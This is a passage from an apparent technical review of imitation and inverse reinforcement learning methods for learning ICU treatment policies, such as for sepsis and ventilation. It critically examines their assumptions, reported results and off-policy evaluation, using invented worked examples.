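Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Cooperative Imitation Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, added a second discriminator to GAIL. Their method, ACIL, first divides the recorded trajectories by whether the patient survived. The adversarial discriminator learns to distinguish survivors' treatment from the generator's decisions, and the generator is trained to make the two hard to distinguish, as in GAIL. The cooperative discriminator learns to distinguish the treatment of patients who died from all other treatment, including the generator's decisions. The generator and this discriminator both do better when the generator's decisions look unlike the treatment of patients who died.

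A related patent, *Adversarial cooperative imitation learning for dynamic treatment*, gives more detail. The generator practises on a patient model, a neural network that compresses the current state and treatment into a short code and predicts the next state from it. The generator's reward is a weighted mix of the two discriminators' signals plus an entropy bonus. When both discriminators are at their best, the generator is solving roughly this problem:

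minimise ω_a × JS(ρ_π, ρ_survived) − ω_b × JS(ρ_π, ρ_died) − λH(π)

Here ρ is an occupancy measure, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, H(π) is the policy's entropy, and ω_a, ω_b and λ are weights.

The second term can push the policy further from the care of patients who died than the survivors' care was. Suppose that, in some state, clinicians gave a vasopressor to 60% of the patients who survived and 80% of those who died. If ω_b is a quarter of ω_a and there is no entropy bonus, the best policy gives the drug 53% of the time, less often than either group received it. This lower rate is sensible if the drug caused some of the deaths, but if clinicians gave it more often to patients who looked sicker, the policy is withholding treatment from people who need it.

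Wang and colleagues report that ACIL improved the likelihood of survival in public medical data, although they estimated this from existing records. Both discriminators have GAIL's form, so ACIL produces a policy but no reward that anyone could read or reuse. *Learning and Assessing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Through Cooperative Imitation Learning* (2022) applied a similar idea to alcohol addiction, and its method also did better than those that learn only from successful treatment.

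Tamboli, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment*, learn from deaths without a patient simulator. Their network predicts the next treatment and the next state, and a separate classifier predicts whether a patient in that state will die. Training discourages treatments that lead to states where the classifier predicts death. They report that the method saves 97.39% of patients, against 43.5% for behaviour cloning on survivors' records. But the classifier used to evaluate the result also guided the training, so the policy may only have learned to score well on it. The figure for cloning also looks too low, because about 77% of the sepsis patients behind the ICU-Sepsis benchmark survived, and a close copy of how clinicians treated survivors should do much better than 43.5%.

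### Good outcomes after poor care

Survival is easy to look up, but it depends on how ill the patient was as well as on the treatment. Mildly ill patients usually survive even poor care, and very ill patients may die despite the best care. In this invented example, staff are less careful with mildly ill patients.

| Patients | Number | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, good care | 400 | 392 | 8 |
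| Mildly ill, poor care | 400 | 376 | 24 |
| Severely ill, good care | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Severely ill, poor care | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Good care lowers the death rate from 6% to 2% in mild illness and from 70% to 50% in severe illness. Yet 72% of the patients who died had received good care, compared with 56% of the survivors. An algorithm without information about severity would therefore learn to prefer poor care.

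Including severity in the state corrects the direction of the signal, but the signal is still weak. Clinicians gave poor care to 50% of the mildly ill patients. Dropping the patients who died removes only 24 of the 400 examples of poor care, so a policy that copied the survivors would still give poor care to 49%. The deaths contain some useful information, since good care was less common among the patients who died than among equally ill survivors. But 90 of the 104 severely ill patients who died had received good care, and ACIL would use all 90 as examples of what to avoid.

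In *Deconfounding Actor-Critic Network with Policy Adaptation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2022) apply reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward to mechanical ventilation. They argue that an algorithm should not penalise every treatment that a dying patient received. They train a model to predict the risk of death within 90 days, and give a decision credit if the predicted risk with the chosen treatment is lower than the average under the current policy. If the average risk is 40% and the risk with the chosen treatment is 30%, the decision earns 0.10 even if the patient later dies.

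They also train on pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, matched on their highest predicted risk during the stay. This keeps the algorithm from simply learning that sicker patients die. But poor treatment can raise a patient's risk. Someone who arrived mildly ill and deteriorated through bad care may be paired with someone gravely ill from the start, which hides the harm. Matching on risk at admission would avoid this, but it would also ignore any later deterioration that treatment did not cause.

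### Grading decisions one at a time

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, also reject the idea of judging a whole stay by how it ended. They grade individual decisions by what happens to the patient next. Their method builds three policies of different quality and then learns a reward that ranks them correctly:

1. A rule, designed with clinicians, flags some decisions as bad.
2. Behaviour cloning on the flagged decisions produces a deliberately bad policy.
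3. Two discriminators like ACIL's train a good policy, which imitates the unflagged decisions and avoids the flagged ones.
4. Cloning an equal mix of the two policies' choices produces a mediocre policy.
5. All three policies choose treatments for the same recorded patient states. A network learns a reward that gives the good policy's choices the highest total and the bad policy's choices the lowest.
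6. Deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains a final policy on this reward.

The main loss in step 5 compares two trajectories at a time:

loss = −log σ(G_better − G_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

G is a trajectory's total learned reward. If the better trajectory scores 2 more than the worse one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 less, the loss is 2.13. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Because the policies substitute their own treatments while the patient's recorded states stay the same, the reward reflects which treatments each policy chooses and contains no new evidence about their effects.

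So the result depends heavily on the rule in step 1. For sepsis, the more successful version gives a decision one point if SOFA then rises, one if lactate rises to a level above 2, and one if mean pressure falls to a level below 65. It flags the decision if the total exceeds the average for patients in similar states. In the invented sixteen-hour record from the first section, the decision to start a vasopressor gets one point because the drug itself raises SOFA. If similar patients average 0.6 points, the rule flags that decision, although the patient is improving.

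Perera and colleagues want the rule to penalise a decision only when a better treatment was available, but it compares each patient with an average over all treatments. Even if every patient in a group had received the same drug, the rule would flag those who responded worst. Chance differences in response even out over many patients, but differences in illness do not. Suppose clinicians give a drug to half the patients in a group, and the rule flags 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones, only because the treated patients were sicker. The drug then makes up 67% of the flagged decisions and 43% of the others, so the learned reward will probably penalise the drug.

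The method also relies on hand-written judgements about SOFA, lactate and blood pressure, as the older hand-written rewards did. Perera and colleagues found that the learned reward was higher for survivors than for patients who died, although they had not trained it on deaths. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SOFA and lactate often rise before a death regardless of treatment.

The study's abstract reports 19,711 sepsis trajectories and 7,234 diabetes trajectories. These figures are hard to reconcile with the methods section, which describes 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and 1,601 diabetes patients from a Singapore hospital, and seems to count one trajectory per patient. From old records, Perera and colleagues estimated sepsis mortality at 21.36% for clinicians, 17.29% for ACIL, 14.76% for the best competing method and 11.87% for Smart Imitator. The reported 19.6% reduction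 is Smart Imitator's improvement over the best competing method, a difference of about 2.9 percentage points. For diabetes, they estimated that 58.22% of patients would have high long-term blood sugar under Smart Imitator, compared with 66.35% under the best competing method.

The sepsis estimate is based on the equivalent of only 860 of the 37,915 test decisions, because the policy often disagreed with the clinicians. The measures also conflict, since ACIL had a lower estimated mortality than the clinicians but a far lower estimated return (0.83 against 9.40). Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite inconsistent evaluation measures as one reason to reassess reinforcement learning for treatment decisions in general.

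Smart Imitator recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. Perera and colleagues cite clinical trials to support this, but mortality was higher in the high-pressure group of the OPTPRESS trial, which is evidence against it.

### Removing care that departs from the consensus

Instead of relying on outcomes, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, compare clinicians with their peers. They first fit a reward to all the records using maximum entropy IRL, which needs no discriminator. They then score each stay by how far its treatments fell short of the best ones under that reward:

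C = exp(average over the stay of (r_given − r_best))

Here r_given is the expected reward of the patient's next state after the treatment the clinician gave, and r_best is the same for the best treatment. If r_given falls short of r_best by 0, 0.1 and 0.5 in three blocks, the average shortfall is 0.2 and C is 0.82. Bovenzi and colleagues remove the lower-scoring half of the stays and fit a second reward to the rest. The score accounts for only the next state, so a treatment that works slowly can lower it.

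They applied the method to 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, all from MIMIC-IV. For low blood pressure, pruning made the lowest-scoring states more extreme. Average lactate in the bottom 25 of the 200 states rose from 4.53 to 5.30, and a blood marker of liver damage more than doubled. Removing half the patients at random barely changed either figure, so having less data does not alone explain the shift. The sepsis reward is harder to believe because, after pruning, the patients in all 25 of the highest-scoring states were breathing pure oxygen, which suggests either failing lungs or a fault in the data.

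The pruned stays were not significantly more or less likely to end in hospital death (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). If about a fifth of the sepsis patients died, a sample of this size would usually have revealed a difference of three percentage points. Which patients appear to have received bad care therefore depends heavily on whether care is judged by survival or by agreement with peers. Bovenzi and colleagues note that death is only one outcome, and a crude one. Unusual treatment may also have harmed some patients and helped others whose clinicians noticed something missing from the chart.

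Consensus is a reasonable standard for describing what most clinicians on a unit want, but a poor one for deciding who is right. In the first section's example of a unit that keeps mean pressure near 75 out of habit, the method would tend to remove the patients of an intensivist who aimed for 65 and used less vasopressor. It would also tend to remove the patients of the first clinicians to adopt a better treatment. Measures that check only imitation would not reveal this problem. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies this weakness in standard evaluations of sepsis policies.

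Pruning can also make the first reward look better than it is. Once the stays that fit it poorly are removed, the remaining records will fit it more closely, whether or not it was correct. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bad first fit could discard good data, and suggest repeating the fit from several random starting points and removing only the stays that score badly every time. They also acknowledge that there may be no clear consensus to find. Ejilemele, in *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data*, likewise notes that records of expert decisions typically mix several kinds of behaviour, which violates the common assumption of a single expert.

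### Separate goals and critical decisions

A method can preserve minority practice by giving it a separate reward. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) develops several such methods, none of which learns by trying treatments on patients. One alternates between sorting demonstrations into groups and fitting a reward to each group, so clinicians with different goals need not share a reward.

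Another method, THEMES, allows the goal to change during a stay. In the invented sixteen-hour record, the clinician raises the patient's blood pressure in the early blocks and reduces treatment in the later ones. A method with one fixed reward must use it to explain both, while THEMES can divide the stay into phases and learn a policy for each. Islam reports that THEMES outperformed simpler methods on three clinical datasets. However, the extra flexibility makes behaviour easier to fit, and a change of goal can be hard to distinguish from an unrecorded change in the patient.

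CCHAL, the most recent method, adds judgements of quality. It starts with a ranking of whole trajectories and works towards individual decisions:

1. It divides the credit or blame for a trajectory among its decisions, using Bayesian statistics.
2. It scores how critical each decision was by comparing expert and non-expert behaviour. If 80% of experts and 30% of non-experts would give a drug in some state, that decision counts for more than one on which they agree.
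3. It learns a reward from pairwise comparisons with failed trajectories, using the Bradley–Terry model.

According to Islam, CCHAL outperformed earlier methods, including its direct predecessor HALIDE, on three sets of hospital records and one from a tutoring program. The HALIDE experiments showed that adding lower-quality demonstrations without ranking them made performance worse. But if the ranking of patients depends on their outcomes, CCHAL has the same problem as ACIL, because "failed" trajectories will include many patients who were simply sicker. The dissertation's real-world trial tested a different method on students in a classroom, so it gives no evidence about patients.

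### Comparing the care of different groups

Researchers can also use learned policies to look for unequal treatment. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose training a policy on the records of one group, such as men with sepsis, and applying it to another, such as women. The policy estimates how clinicians would have treated the women if they had treated women like men, and researchers can compare this with the care the women received. The same procedure could compare patients by race, insurance plan or the guidelines used to treat them.

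The study uses 9,306 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and the records of 54,594 sepsis patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals in New England. Jeong and colleagues describe how they would train the policy with GAIL, using a neural network to simulate patients, but they report results only for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy had an AUROC of 0.83 in predicting treatment categories, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They leave the GAIL results and any measurement of the distance between the groups' policies to future work.

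Plots of the doses clinicians gave show that women tended to receive less vasopressor than men, while fluid volumes were similar for most of the period. Doses also differed between racial groups. The plots do not adjust for how ill the patients were, so they cannot show whether clinicians treated similar patients differently.

Bovenzi and colleagues found that, among patients with low blood pressure, treatment fell further short of the consensus for Black patients than for White patients, and for single patients than for married ones. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). They ran 16 overall tests for group differences, so about one of them could look significant by chance. The result for marital status is too strong to be a chance finding, but they note that age may explain part of it. The paper's introduction links the group differences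 to sepsis, while its results section links them to low blood pressure.

A learned policy alone cannot distinguish a difference in care from a difference in illness. Suppose some patients have identical charts, but clinicians at the bedside can see which are severely ill. The table compares one group of men with two possible groups of women.

| Group | Severely ill | Severe cases given the drug | Mild cases given the drug | All patients given the drug |
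|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Women who are less ill, with equal care | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| Women who are more ill, with worse care | 70% | 70% | 20% | 55% |

A policy trained on the men would give the drug to 55% of the women in either case. For the less ill women, this suggests a gap of 14 percentage points, even though clinicians treated them exactly as they treated the men. For the more ill women, there seems to be no gap, even though clinicians left more of the severe cases untreated. Better measurements of severity would help if staff take them equally often in both groups.

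GAIL's discriminator takes states as well as treatments as input, so it could tell men's records from women's just because one group spent more time with low blood pressure. The comparison therefore has to use treatment probabilities in the same state, which is closer to the distance that Jeong and colleagues propose.

In principle, a reward could explain some differences that a policy cannot. If a drug works less well in one group, clinicians with the same goals will use it differently there. Researchers could fit a transition model to each group and test whether a single reward explains both sets of decisions. But hidden differences in severity would also distort the transition models, and two training runs can give different rewards even on the same patients. A sensible first check is to shuffle the group labels and repeat the analysis many times to see how large a gap arises by chance.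 Researchers should also report how large an unrecorded difference in illness would have to be to explain the gap. In the example, a difference of 20 percentage points in severe illness explains the whole gap.

Comparing patients before and after a guideline change is easier to defend, because the mix of patients is less likely to change abruptly on the same date. The Mass General Brigham records run from 2015 to 2022, so they cover such changes, but they also cover the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the mix of patients. The comparison would therefore work best over short periods just before and after a new guideline.

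## Clinical rewards obtained without a discriminator

With AIRL's discriminator, researchers don't have to choose which features of care to compare, and its restricted form should separate the reward from the shaping term. But the method needs simulated patients, and its training often goes wrong. Several groups have obtained clinical rewards without a discriminator, some from the same kind of treatment records and others from discharge summaries or a language model's medical knowledge.

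### Weighting a reward that is already written

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when clinicians take a patient off a ventilator and how much propofol, a sedative, they give until then. With guidance from clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital, they wrote seven components of the reward, such as keeping vital signs in range and avoiding a return to the ventilator, and used IRL only to find the weights.

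This Bayesian IRL method starts by treating every set of reward weights as equally plausible. It assumes that clinicians choose each treatment with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where α sets how consistent they are, and then favours the weights that best explain the records. For each set of weights it tries, a batch algorithm learns Q directly from recorded steps, so the method needs no transition model.

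The records came from 707 MIMIC-III admissions and were divided into ten-minute blocks. The table shows how often each policy matched the clinicians' choices in the 141 test admissions.

| Weights | Both decisions | Ventilator | Propofol level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Three random sets | 14.1–23.5% | 34.9–45.7% | 39.1–54.1% |

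Learned weights, ranging from 0.02 to 0.28, gained 0.4 percentage points over equal weights of 0.14. A Bayesian method could show how uncertain the weights are by reporting the whole range of plausible values, but Yu and colleagues interpret a single set. The ventilator scores are also less impressive than they look. The average test admission has about 1,060 blocks, and staff might connect or disconnect the ventilator only twice, so a rule that never changed its status would match about 99.8% of decisions.

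The largest learned weight may mean the opposite of what Yu and colleagues conclude. They describe it as the penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. The results fit the formula better than the description. In both sets of weights that matched the ventilator decisions, this term has at least as much weight as the bonus for staying off the ventilator, while in all three random sets it has less. The reward may therefore favour leaving patients on the ventilator. An intensivist can spot this problem because the reward has only seven terms.

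The learned policy also matched sedation decisions better when care had gone badly. It matched 63.4% of them for patients who needed more than one intubation, but only 44.5% for those who needed one and passed their breathing trials. The reward therefore describes the care that Yu and colleagues consider expert less well, and they suggest this is because expert rewards are harder to infer.

### Matching averages instead of training a classifier

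Apprenticeship learning, an older form of IRL, compares the average totals of chosen features under the clinicians and under a candidate policy. Suppose the clinicians' patients average 40 hours at normal pressure and 10 units of vasopressor, while the candidate policy's patients average 40 hours and 25 units. The difference is (0, −15), so the next reward penalises the drug. A new policy trained on that reward uses less of it, and the process repeats until the averages agree. The method could recover an intensivist's unstated wish to limit the dose, but only if dose is one of the features. Yu and colleagues first tried apprenticeship learning but could not get it to converge, partly because their features depended on length of stay.

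The difficult step is finding the candidate policy's averages without treating anyone. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimate them with a neural network that follows the rule

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γμ(s′, a′)

Here φ lists the features of the current step, μ is their expected discounted total from then on, and a′ is the treatment the candidate policy would choose next. μ is calculated the way Q usually is, with a list of features in place of the reward. The calculation uses only recorded steps, so it needs no simulated patients. According to a footnote in the paper, adversarial IRL could not work without trying out candidate policies. A year later, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez replaced that step with iAIRL's lookup of similar patients.

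The estimates are reliable only for policies close to the clinicians'. Lee and colleagues therefore start from an imitation network that predicts both the clinician's treatment and the patient's next state, and they use its hidden layers as the features. They applied the method to vasopressor doses for 17,898 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The method did not converge without this warm start. The final policy matched 79% of the clinicians' decisions, compared with 80% for the imitation network alone, so most of the agreement could come from the starting policy, as with CAIRL.

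An imitation network without the next-state task matched 29% of clinicians' choices, which is suspiciously low for a choice among five doses. If clinicians avoided vasopressors as often here as in the sepsis records from the first section, always choosing "no vasopressor" would match their choices more often than any method in the study.

The learned reward favours a high vasopressor dose when blood pressure is low, heart rate is high or platelets are low. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible, but vasopressors do not treat a low platelet count. The platelet pattern probably arises because sicker patients receive the drug, and a policy cloned from clinicians' decisions would show it too. Because the reward can score the dose in each state directly, it may largely reproduce the clinicians' policy.

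Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, use features that a clinician can interpret. Their reward is a weighted sum of the measurements that a model predicts for the next step under each treatment. For a cancer drug, it would be

R = w₁ × (predicted tumour volume) + w₂ × (predicted side effects)

Both weights should be negative, and their relative size shows how aggressively the doctor treats. The prediction model adjusts for the fact that sicker patients receive more treatment, under the same three causal assumptions as CAIRL. It can also predict what follows an unusual treatment, so the method does not need to start from a near-copy of the clinicians' policy.

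In a simulation where the doctor's true weights were −0.3 and −0.7, the method recovered them more accurately than competing methods over ten runs. A version whose model did not adjust for confounding found the right trade-off, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that used only the latest measurements failed.

Bica and colleagues studied antibiotic decisions for 6,631 MIMIC-III patients. Their policy matched 83.4% of decisions, compared with 73.5% for Lee and colleagues' method and 75.3% for a version of that method with access to the patient's history. Antibiotic courses usually last for days, so repeating the previous decision might also score well.

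Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, as doctors treating infection would expect. But the reward is linear, like the version of CAIRL that gave high lactate a higher reward, so if lower temperature is better, 34°C scores higher than 37°C. Weight size is also an unreliable guide to importance, because a measurement that a drug barely changes within one step needs a large weight to explain any of the prescribing.

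### Guided cost learning for heparin

Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, use the closest relative of AIRL among these methods. They study heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and learn a neural-network reward by guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016. This method fits maximum entropy IRL by raising the reward of recorded trajectories and lowering that of simulated ones. Each simulated trajectory gets the weight

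w = exp(total reward) / (probability of its treatments under the current policy)

The weights correct for trajectories that the current policy produces more often than the reward implies it should. Finn and colleagues' equivalence proof implies that OMG-RL has essentially the same objective as the whole-trajectory adversarial method that AIRL's one-step discriminator replaced.

Like that method, it produces noisy estimates. Lim and Lee simulate stays of up to 20 one-hour steps. If two equally probable 20-hour stays differ by 0.3 in reward per hour, one can receive about 400 times the weight of the other.

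OMG-RL has no discriminator, but it still simulates patients. It uses five neural networks to predict what happens next, and it lowers the estimated value of simulated decisions that the records do not support.

To check the result, Lim and Lee used a reward based on aPTT, a measure of clotting time that clinicians use to adjust heparin. The reward is close to +1 when aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. The policy also scored better on this reward as training progressed. However, the score depends on the learned patient model, and Lim and Lee leave aPTT out of the patient's state. Clinicians probably rely on aPTT more than any other measurement, so its influence may be wrongly attributed to the others.

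The score also varied with the size of the dataset, rising from 11.70 with 100 patients to 19.5 with 500, then unexpectedly falling to 12.74 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest that the extra records varied in quality. Unstable training could produce the same pattern, and repeated runs at each size would help separate the two explanations.

### How uncertain is the reward?

Economists have long estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices, and their standard model gives the same choice probabilities as maximum entropy IRL. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) combines this approach with flexible machine learning and produces confidence intervals.

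Methods without a discriminator start from log π(a | s), the logarithm of the clinicians' treatment probabilities. AIRL's f equals this quantity at its optimum. It can be used to compare policies because it differs from the true reward only by a shaping term, which changes every policy's value by the same amount. In the vasopressor example, log π is −0.22 for giving the drug and −1.61 for withholding it. For a single decision, always giving the drug has a value of −0.22, while the clinicians' policy of giving it 80% of the time has an average value of −0.50. The difference of 0.28 is the same under every reward that fits the clinicians' probabilities.

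An engineer who only wants to compare policies for the same patients, with the same discount factor, therefore needs neither a discriminator nor AIRL's separation of the reward from the shaping term.

To estimate the reward itself, researchers have to fix part of it in advance. One option is to set the reward for no treatment to zero in every state. This is almost the reverse of AIRL's state-only assumption, because it lets the reward vary between treatments but gives an untreated patient the same reward whether they are well or dying. The estimated rewards would describe the immediate appeal of each treatment, not how much clinicians value recovery.

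van der Laan and colleagues correct the estimates for errors in the fitted policy and predictions, then calculate intervals. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 97% of repetitions. They point out that flexible IRL methods, including adversarial ones, generally lack such guarantees. Chang and colleagues' ± figures for CAIRL describe how action matching varied between divisions of the data, so they say nothing about the uncertainty of a reward curve. A confidence band around the lactate curve would show whether its drop above 2 could be noise.

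An interval still depends on the model of the decision-maker being right. One of the applications uses survey data on 731 illnesses among employed people, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying home rather than working, without seeing a doctor in either case, was 0.18 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.43). With a discount factor of 0.99, it was 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37). Each estimate lies outside the other's interval, so choosing the wrong discount factor can matter more than sampling error.

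The theory also requires every treatment to have some minimum probability in every state. This is stricter than the overlap assumption, which is already hard to satisfy with intensive care records.

### Rewards from notes and language models

A treatment record shows what clinicians did, but a discharge summary may also describe how well the treatment worked. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* introduces CN-PR, which learns from these summaries. A language model reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5. A score of 1 is for an abrupt death that better care might have prevented, 2 is for other deaths, and 3 to 5 are for survivors, with higher scores for better recovery. The model also rates how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment.

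The method then compares pairs of stays and learns a reward whose total is higher for the stay with the better score. Pairs count more when the scores are far apart and both summaries are informative. The method doesn't need a transition model or the assumption that the treatment was good, but it needs honest and informative notes, and the people who wrote them already knew how the stay had ended.

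Three clinicians checked 150 summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 versus 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model reads the notes as clinicians do, but not that the score measures the quality of treatment, because recovery, like survival, also depends on how ill the patient was.

Across 25,370 MIMIC-IV stays, the reward therefore probably reflected severity as well as treatment. Its total had a correlation of −0.57 with death in hospital, nearly as strong as the −0.64 for a reward based only on survival. It was also more closely related to days without organ support than the hand-written rewards were. These relationships almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores between patients, so the summaries contain information about outcomes.

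The evidence about treatment is weaker. Patients whose care differed more from the CN-PR policy had fewer days without organ support, even after adjustment for several measures of initial severity. But the policy favours low doses for less severe cases, and a day on a vasopressor counts as a day with organ support. A patient who needed a lot of the drug would often receive care that differed greatly from the policy, and would by definition have fewer support-free days. The study compared the policy with one that chose at random, but a policy that always recommended no treatment would be a better test. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not solve this problem.

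Xu and colleagues use a language model to write the reward itself. Their method, medR, gives the model summary statistics for each measurement and asks it to choose the important ones, repeating the request and keeping those that win a majority vote. Clinicians check the choices. The model then writes many candidate rewards as computer code, all with the form

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ × (cost of the treatment)

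Φ is a health score that gives less credit for old measurements. The first two terms are the kind of shaping term that AIRL is designed to remove. Over a stay, they cancel except for the patient's health at the beginning and end. A plan that restores normal pressure in six hours therefore earns no more reward for health than one that takes three days, if both stays last equally long and end in the same condition. If the program gives the state after discharge a health score of zero, health no longer affects which policy is best, and the best policy is never to treat. Xu and colleagues train their discrete policies with an algorithm that stays close to recorded treatments, which would partly hide this problem.

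They choose among the candidate rewards by checking whether a higher total is associated with better outcomes, more recent measurements and efficient treatment. As printed, the outcome score rises with the time SOFA stays close to its starting value, so it can be lower for a patient whose organs recover. In sepsis, ventilation and dialysis, the resulting policies had estimated scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% above clinicians', but these percentages are not differences in survival.

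medR does not assume that clinicians treat optimally, and its code is easy to inspect. However, it records what a language model considers good care, so it can't reveal a goal that intensivists pursue but rarely write about.

### Inferring limits instead of goals

Clinicians may hold back treatment to stay within a limit. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes a reward as given and infers which states or treatments the decision-maker avoids. Suppose a policy trained on a reward for normal blood pressure gives some patients the maximum vasopressor dose. If clinicians almost never do this, the method infers a limit on the dose. This could capture clinicians' unstated caution without expressing it as a reward.

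Clinicians may avoid a dose because it is dangerous, unnecessary, out of stock or unfamiliar, and the records look much the same in each case. The inferred limit also depends on the given reward. If that reward overstates the benefit of higher pressure, the method will attribute the clinicians' restraint to a safety rule they do not have.

A strict limit on treatment and a penalty for it can also explain the same decisions. Xu and colleagues describe their treatment penalty as equivalent to a constraint. But the two would lead to different decisions for patients who would benefit greatly from a high dose, because a clinician weighing the penalty against the benefit would give it and one observing a strict limit would not. Such patients are rare, and a wrong guess about them could be fatal.

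### What the methods require

| Method | What a clinician can read | Signs of instability | Transition model | Reliance on clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iAIRL and CAIRL | Tree or curves | Small rewards change between iAIRL runs; CAIRL fails without cloning penalty | Yes | Near-optimal decisions |
| Yu and colleagues | Seven weights | Very different weights match equally well | No | Near-optimal decisions |
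| Lee and colleagues | Plots of a network's reward | Fails without warm start | No | Near-optimal decisions |
| Bica and colleagues | One weight per measurement | Low variation in simulation | Yes | Decisions aimed at one linear reward |
| Lim and Lee | Little, since the reward is a neural network | Score falls with more patients | Yes | Near-optimal decisions |
| van der Laan and colleagues | Estimates with intervals | Sensitive to discount factor | Yes, or direct estimates of long-run value | Optimal apart from random variation |
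| CN-PR | Plots of a network's reward | Same ordering of policies in a second hospital | No | Informative notes |
| medR | Computer code | Drafts vary, so the method selects among many | No | Checks on chosen measurements |

None of these studies compares its method with AIRL on the same hospital records, so their match rates cannot show whether a discriminator helps. Yu and colleagues predict ventilator and sedation decisions every ten minutes, while Lee and colleagues predict one of five vasopressor doses every four hours. CN-PR and medR both use sepsis data from MIMIC-IV, but with different patients and different measures of success.

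Of the studies covered here, only Bica and colleagues' directly compares two of these methods on hospital data, their own and successor features. The linear version of CAIRL has a similar reward to theirs but learns the weights with a discriminator. Its implausible preference for high lactate could therefore come from the linear form of the reward, the adversarial training or the patients. Running Bica and colleagues' method on Chang and colleagues' 9,404 stays, with the same time blocks and treatments, would help to show which.

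## Estimating how patients would fare under a learned policy

Researchers cannot treat patients with an untested policy to see whether it improves outcomes, so they estimate how a policy trained on a learned reward would perform from records of patients whom clinicians treated. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it produces figures such as Smart Imitator's estimated sepsis mortality of 11.87%. Action matching cannot show whether a policy improves care, because a better policy has to disagree with clinicians in some cases.

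### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each patient counts. A stay gets a larger weight if the new policy π would have been more likely than the clinicians' policy π_E to choose the treatments in it:

w = the product, over all decisions in the stay, of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_E(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × G over the n recorded stays, where G is a stay's return:

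V_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and each needs one decision. Clinicians give a vasopressor to 80, of whom 60 survive, and withhold it from 20, of whom 10 survive. A new policy would give the drug half the time. Each treated patient therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each untreated patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Estimated survival under the new policy is (60 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5)/100 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the survival rates of the treated (75%) and untreated (50%) patients, which is correct if the two groups were equally ill.

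Researchers have to estimate π_E, usually by behaviour cloning, and small errors in the estimate multiply across decisions. If the fitted probabilities are 10% too low at each of 13 decisions, the weight is nearly four times too large.

The weights also vary enormously over long stays. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied several estimators to a sepsis policy whose true value had to lie between −100 and 100. The unweighted estimates missed that range by many orders of magnitude. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of stays:

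V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate cannot fall outside the range of the recorded returns, but it is biased in small samples and may look plausible even when very little data went into it.

### How few patients are left

Many learned policies are deterministic, which means that they always choose the same treatment in a given state. A stay's weight then drops to zero the first time the clinician does something else. CAIRL's policies agreed with clinicians on about 74% of decisions, and a full-length stay had 35 of them. If agreement at each step were independent of the others, the share of full-length stays that agree throughout would be

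0.74³⁵ ≈ 0.000026, or about 0.0026%

The expected number of matching stays among the 9,404 is about 0.25, so most likely none would match and the estimator would have nothing to average.

In real records, whether clinicians agree with the policy at one step is related to whether they agree at the next. They may agree with a cautious policy for days when a patient needs little treatment, and some stays are short. A few stays would therefore probably keep some weight, but they would be unusual. Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the estimate for sepsis patients in general came from 25 people with about 15 hours of data each. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only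 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

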